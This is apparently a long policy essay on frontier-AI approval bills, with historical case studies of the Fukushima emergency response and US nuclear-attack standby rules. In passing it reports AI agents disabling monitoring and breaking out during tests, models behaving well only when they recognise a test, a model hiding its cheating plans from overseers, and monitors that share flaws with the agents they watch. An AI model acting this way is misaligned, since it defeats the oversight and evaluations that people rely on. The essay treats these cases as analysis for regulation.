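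The July version counted precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is close to Posner's method, and it has a weakness when developers release many models. A model with a 0.1% chance of doing $100 trillion in harm would pass if its benefits exceeded $100 billion. But if companies released 20 such models a year for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. Each approval might look reasonable by itself, so somebody would also have to track the total risk.

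Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The government would place evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use.

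| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| When | Before release | Continuously (July version) | Before internal use and before release |
| What the developer needs | Government approval | Precautions that make the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk (July version) | A model that meets government safety standards |
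| What the government could stop | Release | Development, release or internal use, in an emergency (July version) | Release, and other activity under emergency orders |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would build their successors without people.

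### Harm before release

A licence to release a model comes too late if the model is dangerous before customers get it. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began during a test, and one of the models involved had not been released. The agents that disabled monitoring at OpenAI later in the year were doing internal work. Two members of Congress introduced another bill, to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. The announcement from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, pointed out that the most advanced systems at the largest labs "are not always the ones the public sees".

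The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would therefore have come too late for both incidents. It could make things slightly worse if companies responded by keeping their strongest models for internal use, where the models could still earn money by speeding up research. The SAFE AI Act would close much of this gap because a model would have to pass the Act's tests before staff could use it for work.

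But the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would still have to test the model, and in July the danger came from testing. A government evaluator would have to switch off the model's filters, as OpenAI did, to measure how well it could hack, so the law would have to set rules for the test environment before it set a pass mark. For example, evaluators could start with the model offline and allow an internet connection only after a second person has checked the barriers.

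During training, there is no finished model to approve. The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), at least counted a frontier model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" as possible sources of catastrophic risk, and the emergency orders could stop any development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would apply earlier and would not require an emergency. They might also be easier to enforce, because an inspector can more easily measure how much computing power a company uses than predict what a half-trained model would do.

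### Eighteen months

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show how much frontier models can improve in that time. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. If the SAFE AI Act had become law in April, most of its measures would have taken effect in October 2027, ten months after that report.

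The comparison is limited because hacking is only one skill, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Other dangerous abilities may improve more slowly. Still, standards based on what models could do when Congress passed the law might be obsolete before anyone applied them.

CAISI would need the delay to hire evaluators and write standards. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues that approval under a different federal framework would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An agency that began without them would have to delay every model or approve models it had barely examined.

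Congress could shorten the wait for the parts that need less preparation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days for its main rules, including the rules for licensing verifiers. A similar deadline for rules on test environments and internal use would address the kinds of incident that have already happened, while CAISI worked on the harder question of which models are safe to release.

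### California and the verifiers

California may act before Congress does. After the governor's administration recommended independent testing on 18 November 2026, lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that other bills from the first day of the new session target AI systems that improve themselves.

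The legislature had considered private verification before. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. In its early form, the bill offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Lawmakers did not pass SB 813 that year, and they also removed the audit requirement from SB 53.

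That protection would have served society poorly in bounded disasters. Courts might still work after one, and a developer could use its certificate as a defense against the people it had injured, even if the verifier had missed an obvious fault. In a strict loss of control, society would lose nothing by granting the protection, because nobody could sue anyway, but for the same reason it would give developers little extra incentive to prevent one. The Institute for Security and Technology prefers liability for severe harm with no blanket protection, because developers might otherwise face no consequences for breaching their other duties.

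Federal law could still override California's rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A Senate draft in September combined a similar override with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws. But the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, would still suspend state laws on model development for three years.

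### What 24 experts thought in early 2025

Experts doubted measures like these before Congress considered them. RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy in January and February 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts judge the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses.

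Over three rounds, the experts assessed how desirable and how feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were as ways to make a catastrophe less likely. They rated most categories as uncertain on both counts, and grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them with each round. Their two favourites were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what.

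That is close to a list of what the three federal proposals contain. The result does not show that approval would fail if Congress enacted it, because a measure can do badly in such a study simply for having little chance of passing. Voluntary standards, by contrast, are feasible partly because companies can ignore them. An "uncertain" category could be one that nearly all panelists found middling or one that split the panel, and a legislator would want to know which.

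The experts also thought that Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years. They answered more than a year before the 2026 intrusions, and politics has changed since. In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Even so, the panel may be right. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least 13 Republicans would have to join the Democrats, and the president could still veto the bill. The SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor sits in the House.

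### Weak tests

An approval regime can only be as good as its tests. If companies submitted 1,000 models over the years and ten were dangerous, a test might catch eight of the ten but also wrongly flag 99 of the 990 safe models. If each wrongly blocked model cost society $1 billion, stopping the eight disasters would cost $99 billion. The regime would be worth having if the average disaster would cost more than about $12.4 billion.

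By that standard, approval would be well worth its cost if it prevented a disaster close to the scale of a pandemic, but not if it prevented only accidents that barely reach Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. But the calculation assumes that a dangerous model is as easy to test as any other. A capable model might recognise the test and behave well during it. If the test then caught only one of the ten dangerous models, the disaster this prevented would have to cost more than $99 billion to justify the regime.

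There is some evidence for this worry. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing them down. A developer that trains a model until it passes the government's test could accidentally get the same result. People might also trust an approved model more than they should and give it access to systems they would otherwise have kept closed.

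Defenders can reply that an approver does not have to rely on the model's behaviour alone. It can ask how the company trained the model, how securely it stores the weights, what went wrong in earlier versions and whether it can switch off every copy. Evaluators who work inside the company would see failed tests as well as the successful one in the final report. An approver can also require the developer to prove that the model is safe, so that poor evidence delays approval instead of making it easier. This would delay safe models much more too, so it makes sense only for the few systems that could do irreversible damage.

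### Capture and flight

An approval regime also gives existing companies a chance to shape the rules and keep newcomers out. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, before the political mood turned against regulation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff welcomes the fact that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", though a sceptic would ask what they expect to gain from it.

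The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed part of this by requiring only companies that had spent at least $10 billion to hire a verifier. Start-ups would therefore have little reason to object that the requirement kept them out of the market. But verifiers would then depend on very few customers. With about five frontier labs of roughly equal size, a strict verifier that lost one client could lose a fifth of its possible market. Before 2008, credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to please the banks that paid them. The bill would have required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. This might expose the problem, but verifiers would still depend on the few companies they checked.

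Government evaluators do not need to please clients, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with so few labs, they could be faster as well as more independent. But a government that must approve every model can delay one for political reasons, and the secret order against Anthropic in June makes this easy to imagine. Published standards, decision deadlines and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, though a company in a hurry might still prefer to please the officials.

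Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objected to audits in an earlier draft because they could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Evaluators would learn things that rivals would pay for. Congress could bar them from working for a competitor for some years, as companies often do with their own engineers, but that would make it harder to recruit qualified evaluators.

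The hardest objection to answer is that development may move abroad. Approval works reasonably well for foreign companies that want American customers, since the government can hold them to the same conditions as domestic ones. It works badly for training and internal use, which a company could move to a country with looser rules, and for weights that anyone can download from a foreign website. Moving would not be easy, because frontier developers need enormous data centres, many of which are in the United States. A few months' delay might also hurt American companies less than critics fear if customers value a model that has passed a serious test.

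If a foreign rival is close behind, though, every American delay gives it time to catch up, and it may be less careful. A strict loss of control would harm Americans just as much if it began abroad. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if other governments would make their own developers wait too.

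## Fukushima and the regulator that lost its emergency centre

An agency that licenses a product or orders it off the market needs an office with electricity, working telephones and staff who can get to their desks. Assumption (6), that courts, communications, power and payments work, covers all of this. The Fukushima disaster in Japan showed what happens to an emergency law when that assumption fails. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast, and a tsunami more than 15 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Three reactors melted down. More than 110,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, the government's inquiry.

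### The law before March 2011

Japan already had a law for nuclear emergencies, the Nuclear Emergency Preparedness Act, which parliament passed in 1999 after an accident at a nuclear fuel factory. The committee describes the procedure in a chapter of its interim report, *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* (2011). It had four steps:

1. The operator gives notice. The head of the plant must tell the authorities about certain serious events, such as losing all alternating-current (AC) power for five minutes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, planned to do this by fax within 15 minutes.
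2. The prime minister declares an emergency. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), checks whether the event is serious enough, and the industry minister reports it to the prime minister, who then leads a national headquarters.
3. Officials open a local headquarters in an "off-site centre" no more than 20 km from the plant. A vice-minister leads a team from the ministries, the prefecture, the nearby towns and the operator.
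4. The prime minister delegates powers to the head of the local headquarters. Without them, the head can run the centre but cannot give orders to local governments.

Delegation resembled pre-delegated authority but lacked its main advantage, because the prime minister had to hand over the powers after the emergency had begun.

### From the notice to the declaration

The earthquake struck at 14:46. At 15:42 Masao Yoshida, the head of the plant, gave notice that the plant had lost AC power. At about 16:45 TEPCO reported that it might be unable to pump water into two of the reactors, which counted as a nuclear emergency.

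The Act required the prime minister, Naoto Kan, to declare the emergency immediately. The industry minister asked for the declaration at about 17:42, but Kan had questions about the reactors and the law. The officials had brought no legal texts and could not answer many of his questions. Kan then left for a meeting of party leaders and gave approval by 18:30, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* (2012), a chapter of the committee's final report. The government issued the declaration at 19:03, more than two hours after TEPCO's report.

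The tsunami did not cause this delay. The committee concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) that the declaration should have come before the search for details. At 20:50 the prefecture's governor told residents within 2 km of the plant to evacuate, 33 minutes before the national government ordered everyone within 3 km to leave.

### The off-site centre in Okuma

The off-site centre stood in the town of Okuma, about 5 km from the plant, and the earthquake disrupted almost everything it depended on.

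| What the centre needed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Electricity | The grid failed. The emergency generator started, but the earthquake had broken its fuel pump, so it stopped when the reserve tank ran dry. Power returned at about 1:00 on 12 March. |
| Communications | The government's dedicated lines stopped working at 16:43. Ordinary phone lines were congested and went dead at noon the next day, when batteries at the phone company's base station ran out. Staff relied on three satellite phones. |
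| Staff | The vice-minister got stuck in traffic in Tokyo and arrived by military helicopter around midnight. Only one of six nearby towns sent anyone. The health ministry sent nobody until 21 March. |
| Maps | The maps covered a radius of 10 km, but the evacuation zone grew to 20 km. |
| Supplies | The centre was itself inside the evacuation zone from early on 12 March. Deliveries stopped, and food, water and fuel began to run short around 13 March. |
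| A backup site | The designated building in Minamisoma had no room, because officials were already using it to deal with the earthquake and tsunami. Radiation was rising there too. |

The centre also had no filters to keep out radioactive particles. Another ministry had pointed out in February 2009 that several off-site centres lacked such protection, but NISA did not install filters. Its officials thought the concrete walls would give enough protection and that a radioactive cloud would pass quickly, so staff could turn off the ventilation.

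The committee's interim report listed radiation inside the building among the reasons staff had to leave, but its later findings make that reason look weaker. Witnesses had spoken of 100 to 200 microsieverts an hour indoors on the morning of 15 March. The final report puts the level at about 15, compared with about 1,870 outdoors. At 15 microsieverts an hour, it would take about nine months to reach 100 millisieverts, the limit for emergency workers at the time. This calculation excludes any radioactive material people breathed in, and conditions could have got worse, so filters would still have been worth having. But the centre had no deliveries and hardly any phones, so staff would probably have had to move anyway.

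On 15 March the staff moved to the prefecture's offices in Fukushima City, where communications improved. Members of the medical team left a hospital in Okuma before soldiers had finished moving its patients.

The prime minister never delegated the powers to the local headquarters, although the government's annual drills had included this step. NISA officials brought a draft announcement to their meeting with Kan on the first evening but did not ask for approval. They also emailed it to the prime minister's office, where nobody followed it up. The local headquarters kept asking whether it had the powers and never got a clear answer, so it assumed it did and made decisions on evacuation. A town that refused to comply would have had a good legal argument.

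NISA also lost its own source of information at the plant. Five of its staff stayed there after the earthquake and reported by a satellite phone in a vehicle parked outside. They left at about 5:00 on 12 March, after radiation made the vehicle hard to reach, and NISA had nobody at the plant for more than 26 hours. The first reactor building exploded during that time, and the officials and TEPCO executives advising the prime minister learned of it from television. Four inspectors returned on the morning of 13 March on the minister's instructions, but they stayed indoors and passed on figures that TEPCO gave them.

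### One cause for both failures

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that are supposed to back each other up. The earthquake and tsunami created the nuclear emergency and also disabled much of the government's means of dealing with it. The committee found that the government had written its emergency manual assuming that the off-site centre would work. NISA had begun to consider disasters that combine an earthquake with a nuclear accident, but the government's disaster council was not asked to review the problem until three days before the earthquake.

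This kind of weakness is easy to miss, and a drill on a calm day would not reveal it, because the centre works on almost every ordinary day. Suppose it is out of action one day in 1,000. If severe accidents happened at random times, the regulator would lose the centre in one accident in 1,000. But if half of all severe accidents follow an earthquake, and such earthquakes disable the centre four times out of five, the regulator will lose it in about 40% of severe accidents.

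Radiation monitoring failed for the same reason. The tsunami swept away many monitoring posts, and others lost power. SPEEDI, a system for forecasting the spread of radiation, could not get data on what the reactors were releasing. It could still estimate which way the radiation would travel, and the committee thought this could have helped towns choose better evacuation routes. But none of the responsible agencies thought to use it that way.

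So the earthquake does not excuse all of the communication failures. TEPCO's video link between the plant and its head office kept working, and staff at the off-site centre could use it from the early hours of 12 March. But hardly anyone at NISA's emergency centre in Tokyo knew about the link, and NISA did not install terminals for it until 31 March, almost three weeks after the earthquake.

### Fukushima Daini and Onagawa

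Two other nuclear plants, Fukushima Daini and Onagawa, went through the same earthquake and tsunami without a meltdown. Fukushima Daini also belonged to TEPCO and relied on the same off-site centre. Onagawa, further north, belonged to the Tohoku Electric Power Company.

Height and electricity seem to have made the biggest difference. Onagawa's reactor buildings stood 14.8 metres above the sea, compared with about 10 metres at Daiichi, according to Kobayashi's *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency*, part of an independent review ten years after the accident. Daini still had electricity from outside, so its staff worked in much better conditions than those at Daiichi, who lost most of their instruments when the power failed.

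But the committee also found differences in skill. Daini's operators generally checked that a new way of pumping water into a reactor worked before they stopped using the old one. At Daiichi's reactor 3, operators shut down a cooling system without a replacement ready, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours.

The other two plants also improvised well. Daini's managers sent an experienced reactor operator into the control room as a go-between, so they could get answers without interrupting the crew. When they asked head office for 4,000 tonnes of cooling water, they got 4,000 litres of drinking water, so they began restoring a pipeline from a nearby river. They also drew electricity from Tohoku Electric's lines. When a fire broke out at Onagawa, the local fire brigade could not come, so the plant's own brigade put it out. Managers there left the video link to head office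 switched off, partly to keep senior executives from confusing the discussion.

Yoshida had similar freedom at Daiichi. Under TEPCO's emergency plan, the head of the plant made the decisions on site and could exceed the normal limits of the job if necessary. This pre-delegated authority did not depend on the off-site centre, but it was still open to interference. On 12 March a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and strongly urged him to suspend injecting seawater into a reactor while the politicians considered it.

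The loss of the off-site centre therefore did not cause the meltdowns. Daini avoided a meltdown with the same centre out of action. At Daiichi, NISA's instructions had almost no effect, often because Yoshida's staff had already done what NISA wanted or were about to. The loss of the centre probably did the most harm to residents, whose towns received evacuation orders late and without details. NISA's failure to require better flood protection years earlier mattered far more for the reactors. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a study requested by the US Congress, found that TEPCO and NISA had left critical equipment exposed to flooding despite mounting evidence that the plant's tsunami protection was inadequate.

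### Rules for events beyond the design basis

Nuclear regulators traditionally require plants to withstand a list of "design-basis" events, such as an earthquake of a certain strength. Events that are more severe or missing from the list are "beyond design basis". The National Research Council concluded that these events account for most of the risk of reactor core damage, so a plant could meet every requirement on the list and still be exposed to most of that risk.

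In 2019 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.155, that made permanent much of what it had ordered after Fukushima. The rule requires operators to assume that a natural disaster has cut off all AC power and the normal supply of cooling water, and to plan how to keep every reactor on the site cool. They don't have to predict what the disaster will be. Under this approach, which the industry calls FLEX, operators first use the equipment already installed, then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the plant, and finally bring in supplies from elsewhere. The industry keeps those outside supplies in Memphis and Phoenix, so that one disaster is unlikely to destroy both stores.

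This is the same idea as limiting what a bank's AI agent can do without knowing what it will try. But the rule requires operators to protect the portable equipment only against natural events as severe as those the plant was designed to withstand. A bigger flood could destroy the pumps meant for it, and the plant would have to wait for supplies from outside.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority supports the response at the plant, while an office of about 50 people in the Cabinet Office coordinates evacuation and the rest of the off-site response. Each plant must keep enough emergency equipment to last seven days. Towns within 30 km of a plant now need evacuation plans; the limit used to be 8 to 10 km. Suzuki notes in *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion of the ten-year review, that off-site centres must be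 5 to 30 km from the plant and that the rules for them now take account of tsunamis and radiation.

France has a rapid response force, FARN, that must get equipment to any nuclear plant within 12 hours. If the regulator finds that FARN cannot do this and the operator does not fix the problem, the regulator may suspend the plants concerned.

These countries keep the equipment in different places. Pumps at the plant are available at once, but the same tsunami or terrorist attack could destroy them along with the reactor's own pumps. Pumps stored 500 km away will survive but may arrive too late. The United States uses both, which looks safest if the pumps kept at the plant can cool the fuel until the others arrive.

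### What the ten-year review found lacking

Japanese power companies also set up a support centre in the town of Mihama, with robots and heavy machinery. But there is only one, and its trucks would need at least 31 hours to reach the Tomari plant in the north. At Daiichi, the first reactor building exploded about 24 hours after the tsunami. Kobayashi points out that the centre is also voluntary, so the regulator does not check whether it would be effective.

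A more serious gap is that nobody has the job of taking over if the operator loses control. In France, a specialist robotics company and the armed forces take over if FARN has no prospect of ending the accident within 72 hours. Suzuki reports that Japanese officials treated a role for the military inside a plant as almost taboo. The operator has to act first because it knows where the valves are, but it is a private company whose staff have not agreed to risk their lives. Unless the government decides beforehand who will go in, it will have to decide while the reactor is overheating.

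Suzuki's broadest criticism is of what the review calls "homework" regulation, in which the regulator sets detailed tasks, the companies complete them, and everyone then believes the plants are safe. A similar belief helped leave Japan unprepared before 2011. Suzuki would prefer the regulator to set goals and discuss with each company how to meet them. Charles Casto, who led the American team in Japan in 2011, makes a related complaint that US FLEX equipment "covers the last war" and might be less useful against a cyberattack.

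The criticism seems fair, but homework has advantages. An inspector can check whether a plant has seven days of fuel. A goal such as preventing harm to residents leaves much more room for argument, and the companies usually know more than the regulator. Japan's regulators had also been too close to the companies before 2011, and Suzuki acknowledges that this is why the new authority keeps its distance from them.

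### How far the lesson carries over to AI

An AI developer, the agency that supervises it and the data centre that runs its models all need electricity and networks, and often share them. If an AI agent disabled the phone and internet networks around San Francisco, for whatever reason, a developer there might be unable to file a report through California's online portal, and officials might be unable to reach the data centre's duty manager. Some remedies from Fukushima would apply directly, such as a second office in another region, tested satellite phones, and people on site who already have the power to act. Cold War officials went much further and wrote rules for the United States that would take effect after a nuclear attack without any central command.

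AI regulators could also create a common cause of failure themselves. Mills and Reed and colleagues want regulators to use AI to supervise AI. If the supervising system were built on the same model as the agents it watched, one flaw could make the agents misbehave and keep the supervisor from noticing. If both ran in the same cloud, one outage could stop the regulator from monitoring the agents while copies of them kept running elsewhere. Sharing a model or a cloud to save money would repeat the mistake of putting the emergency centre 5 km from the reactor.

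Other features of the disaster have no equivalent in AI. Everyone knew where the reactors were, and a reactor cannot copy itself to another town or act against its operators. Distance usually protects a backup office well from an earthquake, but a hostile agent might look for that office, and distance would not help if both offices used the same passwords and software. An AI regulator therefore needs backups that work differently, such as radio and paper, as well as backups in other places.

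A power cut makes a reactor more dangerous, because its fuel keeps producing heat after it shuts down and pumps have to remove it, whereas an AI system stops without electricity. A long blackout that closed the regulator's office could therefore also stop a rogue system in the same region, once the data centre's generators ran out of fuel, though the blackout would not affect copies elsewhere.

Speed is the other big difference. At Daiichi, TEPCO's executives thought the batteries for the cooling systems would last about eight hours, and a team that arrived within 12 hours with pumps and generators could have helped. Against agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face, a team like FARN would probably arrive too late.

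## US rules written to take effect after a nuclear attack

American planners in the 1950s and 1960s expected a nuclear attack to destroy Washington and cut the surviving officials off from one another, so they wrote rules that banks, railways and post offices could still follow. Unlike Japan's emergency law, which depended on an off-site centre that stopped working when officials needed it, these rules did not assume that courts, communications, power and payments would work (assumption 6).

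### Plan D-Minus

The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959) described a scenario in which a Soviet attack left 48 million Americans dead or dying, 12 million injured, and about 120 million unhurt. Washington was in ruins, though a relocated presidential office still functioned. About 100,000 of 1.6 million hospital beds were usable. Surviving phone lines could carry little beyond the most urgent calls. In the damaged areas, the monetary system had collapsed, and people were bartering and looting.

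The planners wrote as many orders as possible beforehand. They sorted the president's orders by when he might need them. He would issue "H-hour" orders, such as a proclamation of national emergency, at the moment of attack. He would issue "D-day" orders, such as one giving the Treasury his powers over banks, as soon as possible that day. Others, such as a request for Congress to declare war, would wait until conditions called for them.

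Most of the plan was a set of draft orders, and the president would still decide which to issue. A few authorisations would take effect automatically on an enemy attack. Until central control returned, federal officials around the country were to act on directives they already held.

### The Code of Emergency Federal Regulations

In peacetime, the US government publishes new rules in a daily journal, the Federal Register. Lefkowitz's *A well-regulated apocalypse* traces the planned replacement to a 1956 law that let the president suspend normal publication during an attack and set up another system. The result was the Code of Emergency Federal Regulations, a secret collection of standby rules that first appeared in July 1965. An Emergency Federal Register would have added new rules after the attack. According to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*, the Federal Register's director was supposed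 to publish the emergency version from Mount Weather, a government bunker in Virginia.

The first edition had 21 chapters, one for each agency, but most contained only a heading. The Code reserved jobs as elevator operators for veterans before it had a chapter from the Agriculture Department. That chapter, added in 1977, included rules for food processors.

Some agencies had been more thorough. The housing agency had written five orders that needed only a date and a signature, including one to open federal housing to refugees. The Post Office would deliver letters of up to eight ounces free. Intercity bus companies within 100 miles of an attacked town would have to take anyone who asked as far as 300 miles, at the normal fare. If the forms for a railway worker's pension had burned, the pension board would accept any piece of writing with the necessary information.

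### Emergency Banking Regulation No. 1

The banking rules were among the most complete. Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson signed them on 10 January 1961, and they covered almost everyone who took deposits, including credit unions and post office savings counters. That March, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sent a copy, *Emergency Banking Regulation No. 1* (1961), to every bank in its district, with a letter asking each to "place it in your emergency binder".

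| Clause | What it did | Lost function it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Relied on a 1917 wartime law | A Congress able to pass a new law |
| Start | Took effect "immediately after an attack upon the United States" | An official to declare the emergency |
| Staying open | Made every bank and branch keep its normal hours if it could, with or without a head office | Instructions from head office |
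| Closing or moving | Let a branch close or move if it was unsafe or had lost essential staff or facilities, and report this afterwards | A supervisor to give permission |
| Borrowing | Let banks lend to one another regardless of federal or state limits | Normal sources of ready money |
| Standing in | Let one bank do another's work by agreement | Banks that the attack had put out of action |
| Cash | Limited withdrawals to customary purposes and amounts, allowed rationing and barred hoarding | Deliveries of new banknotes, and public confidence |
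| Transfers | Limited payments from existing balances to the war effort, living costs, taxes, wages and earlier debts | Central control of the economy |
| Records | Made banks keep each cheque of $1,000 or more, or a copy of it | Inspectors to check payments at the time |
| New loans | Required the borrower and a bank to certify an essential purpose in writing | Central control of credit |
| Missing staff | Let any employee doing the work take decisions if nobody authorised was there | Managers |
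| Good faith | Protected people from liability for honest mistakes, except under contracts | Courts and lawyers who could settle doubts beforehand |
| Ending | Let the Treasury secretary revise or end the rules | None, since somebody still had to hold that office |

The clause on records only requires banks to keep each cheque of $1,000 or more, or a photograph of both sides, so that somebody could look for abuse later. Lefkowitz instead reads it as an order to hold those cheques back.

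Suppose the attack destroyed Dallas, and the manager of a small-town bank branch was there that day. The senior teller could open the branch the next morning without asking anyone. A customer could withdraw her usual amount of cash for groceries, but not all her savings. A farmer could pay his workers and last month's feed bill, because he owed that money before the attack. He could not use his savings to buy a neighbour's land. He could buy a new tractor only if the teller thought it vital to the war effort, and the teller would not be personally liable for an honest mistake.

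### Acting without a phone call

The teller could do all this because the rules had taken effect automatically and a copy was in the building. The rules were also simple enough to apply without training. Anyone who works in a bank knows roughly how much cash people normally withdraw, but a teller in a town with no phone could not have used a formula based on the national money supply.

The teller also already had the legal power to act. This is a strong form of pre-delegated authority, because it went to whoever was doing the work. Higher up, the planners relied more on lines of succession, which named the officials who would take over if their superiors were dead or missing. Anderson also signed an order giving the Federal Reserve's board wide powers over banks from the moment of attack, and the board could delegate them.

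By 1984, each regional Federal Reserve Bank was to use the Federal Reserve Board's powers if it could not reach the board. *Money, Credit, and Banking in a National Security Emergency*, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's guidance for state and local leaders, said that an isolated region should presume these rules were in force, so its regional bank could act without waiting for a message.

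The regulation's weakest clause was the last, which would have kept the limits on people's savings in place until a Treasury secretary lifted them. If nobody could establish who the secretary was, each bank would have had to decide for itself when the emergency was over.

### Would anyone have taken the money?

The planners did not expect the rules to work everywhere. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sent out Annex 27 to the national civil defence plan, which assumed that heavily damaged areas would at first have no functioning money economy. The annex aimed to keep banks and shops going in undamaged areas, and rejected barter and "police" rule without money as alternatives. It also concluded that federal headquarters could not run the system in the first period after an attack, so state and local authorities would have to administer much of it.

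To prepare for a nuclear attack, the Federal Reserve kept a wall of banknotes nine feet high in a bunker at Culpeper, Virginia, well into the 1980s, according to Time. After an attack, banks were to accept cheques drawn on banks that no longer existed.

But the rules could not make anyone accept the money. *On Reorganizing After Nuclear Attack*, a RAND paper (Brown, 1968), describes a loop in which the government needs staff, the staff need wages they can spend, and people accept the money only if they expect a government to back it. Once one of these collapses, the other two may follow, and it is hard to restart any of them alone.

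Brown imagined an undamaged Tennessee town, "Parville", four weeks after an attack. Its population has grown from 40,000 to 150,000. A gallon of petrol trades for about $50 and a can of corn for $70. The owner of a textile mill can find plenty of workers, but none will work for money. The banks are closed, and he doesn't know what his cloth is worth or whether he is bankrupt. He asks the local chamber of commerce for help. The chamber asks the town, the town asks the county, and the request passes up through each level of government to a federal government that barely functions.

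The story is deliberately grim, and Brown assumed that nobody had taken special precautions. Parville's banks might have opened under the banking regulation, but a shopkeeper who thinks dollars will soon be worthless has no reason to sell corn for them. The price freeze in Annex 27 could have made this worse, because the shopkeeper would have had to sell at the old price or hide the corn. Brown suggested that the government should be ready to take over the food industry so that people could rely on dollars to buy food, but had only low to moderate confidence that such measures would work.

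Between 1963 and 1973 the civil defence agency spent more than $17 million on research into recovery. Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979) reviewed this work for FEMA in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* and held more than 40 meetings with experts. They concluded that no single factor would rule out recovery, but that nobody could prove the country would recover. There would probably be plenty of food for the survivors, for instance, but the problem would be transporting it. The main unanswered questions concerned human behaviour, political disorganisation and restarting the economy.

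The experts disagreed about how survivors would behave. Some expected riots and anarchy, with people too angry at their leaders to cooperate. Others had studied earlier disasters and thought most people would cooperate with any plan that seemed sensible. The economists disagreed too. One wanted to decentralise economic decisions and restore private property quickly. Another thought the government might have to nationalise much of what was left, because otherwise some owners would be ruined while others made a fortune by luck.

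The finding that no single factor would prevent recovery doesn't rule out that several together could. Brown had already pointed out that researchers usually studied one institution at a time and tacitly assumed that the government was intact and money still worked. Each problem might be solvable if the others were already solved, but after a real attack people would have had to solve them all at once.

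Greene and colleagues also wrote that realistic plans for managing the surviving economy did not exist, although the Code was by then 14 years old. They could be right despite the Code, because it set out which payments banks should allow and which loads trucking companies should carry first, but a mill owner could not learn from it what to produce or whether anyone would pay for it. The banking rules would probably have been most useful for the first few weeks in a region that the bombs had missed, and much less useful after the attack that Plan D-Minus described.

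### False assurance and too much power

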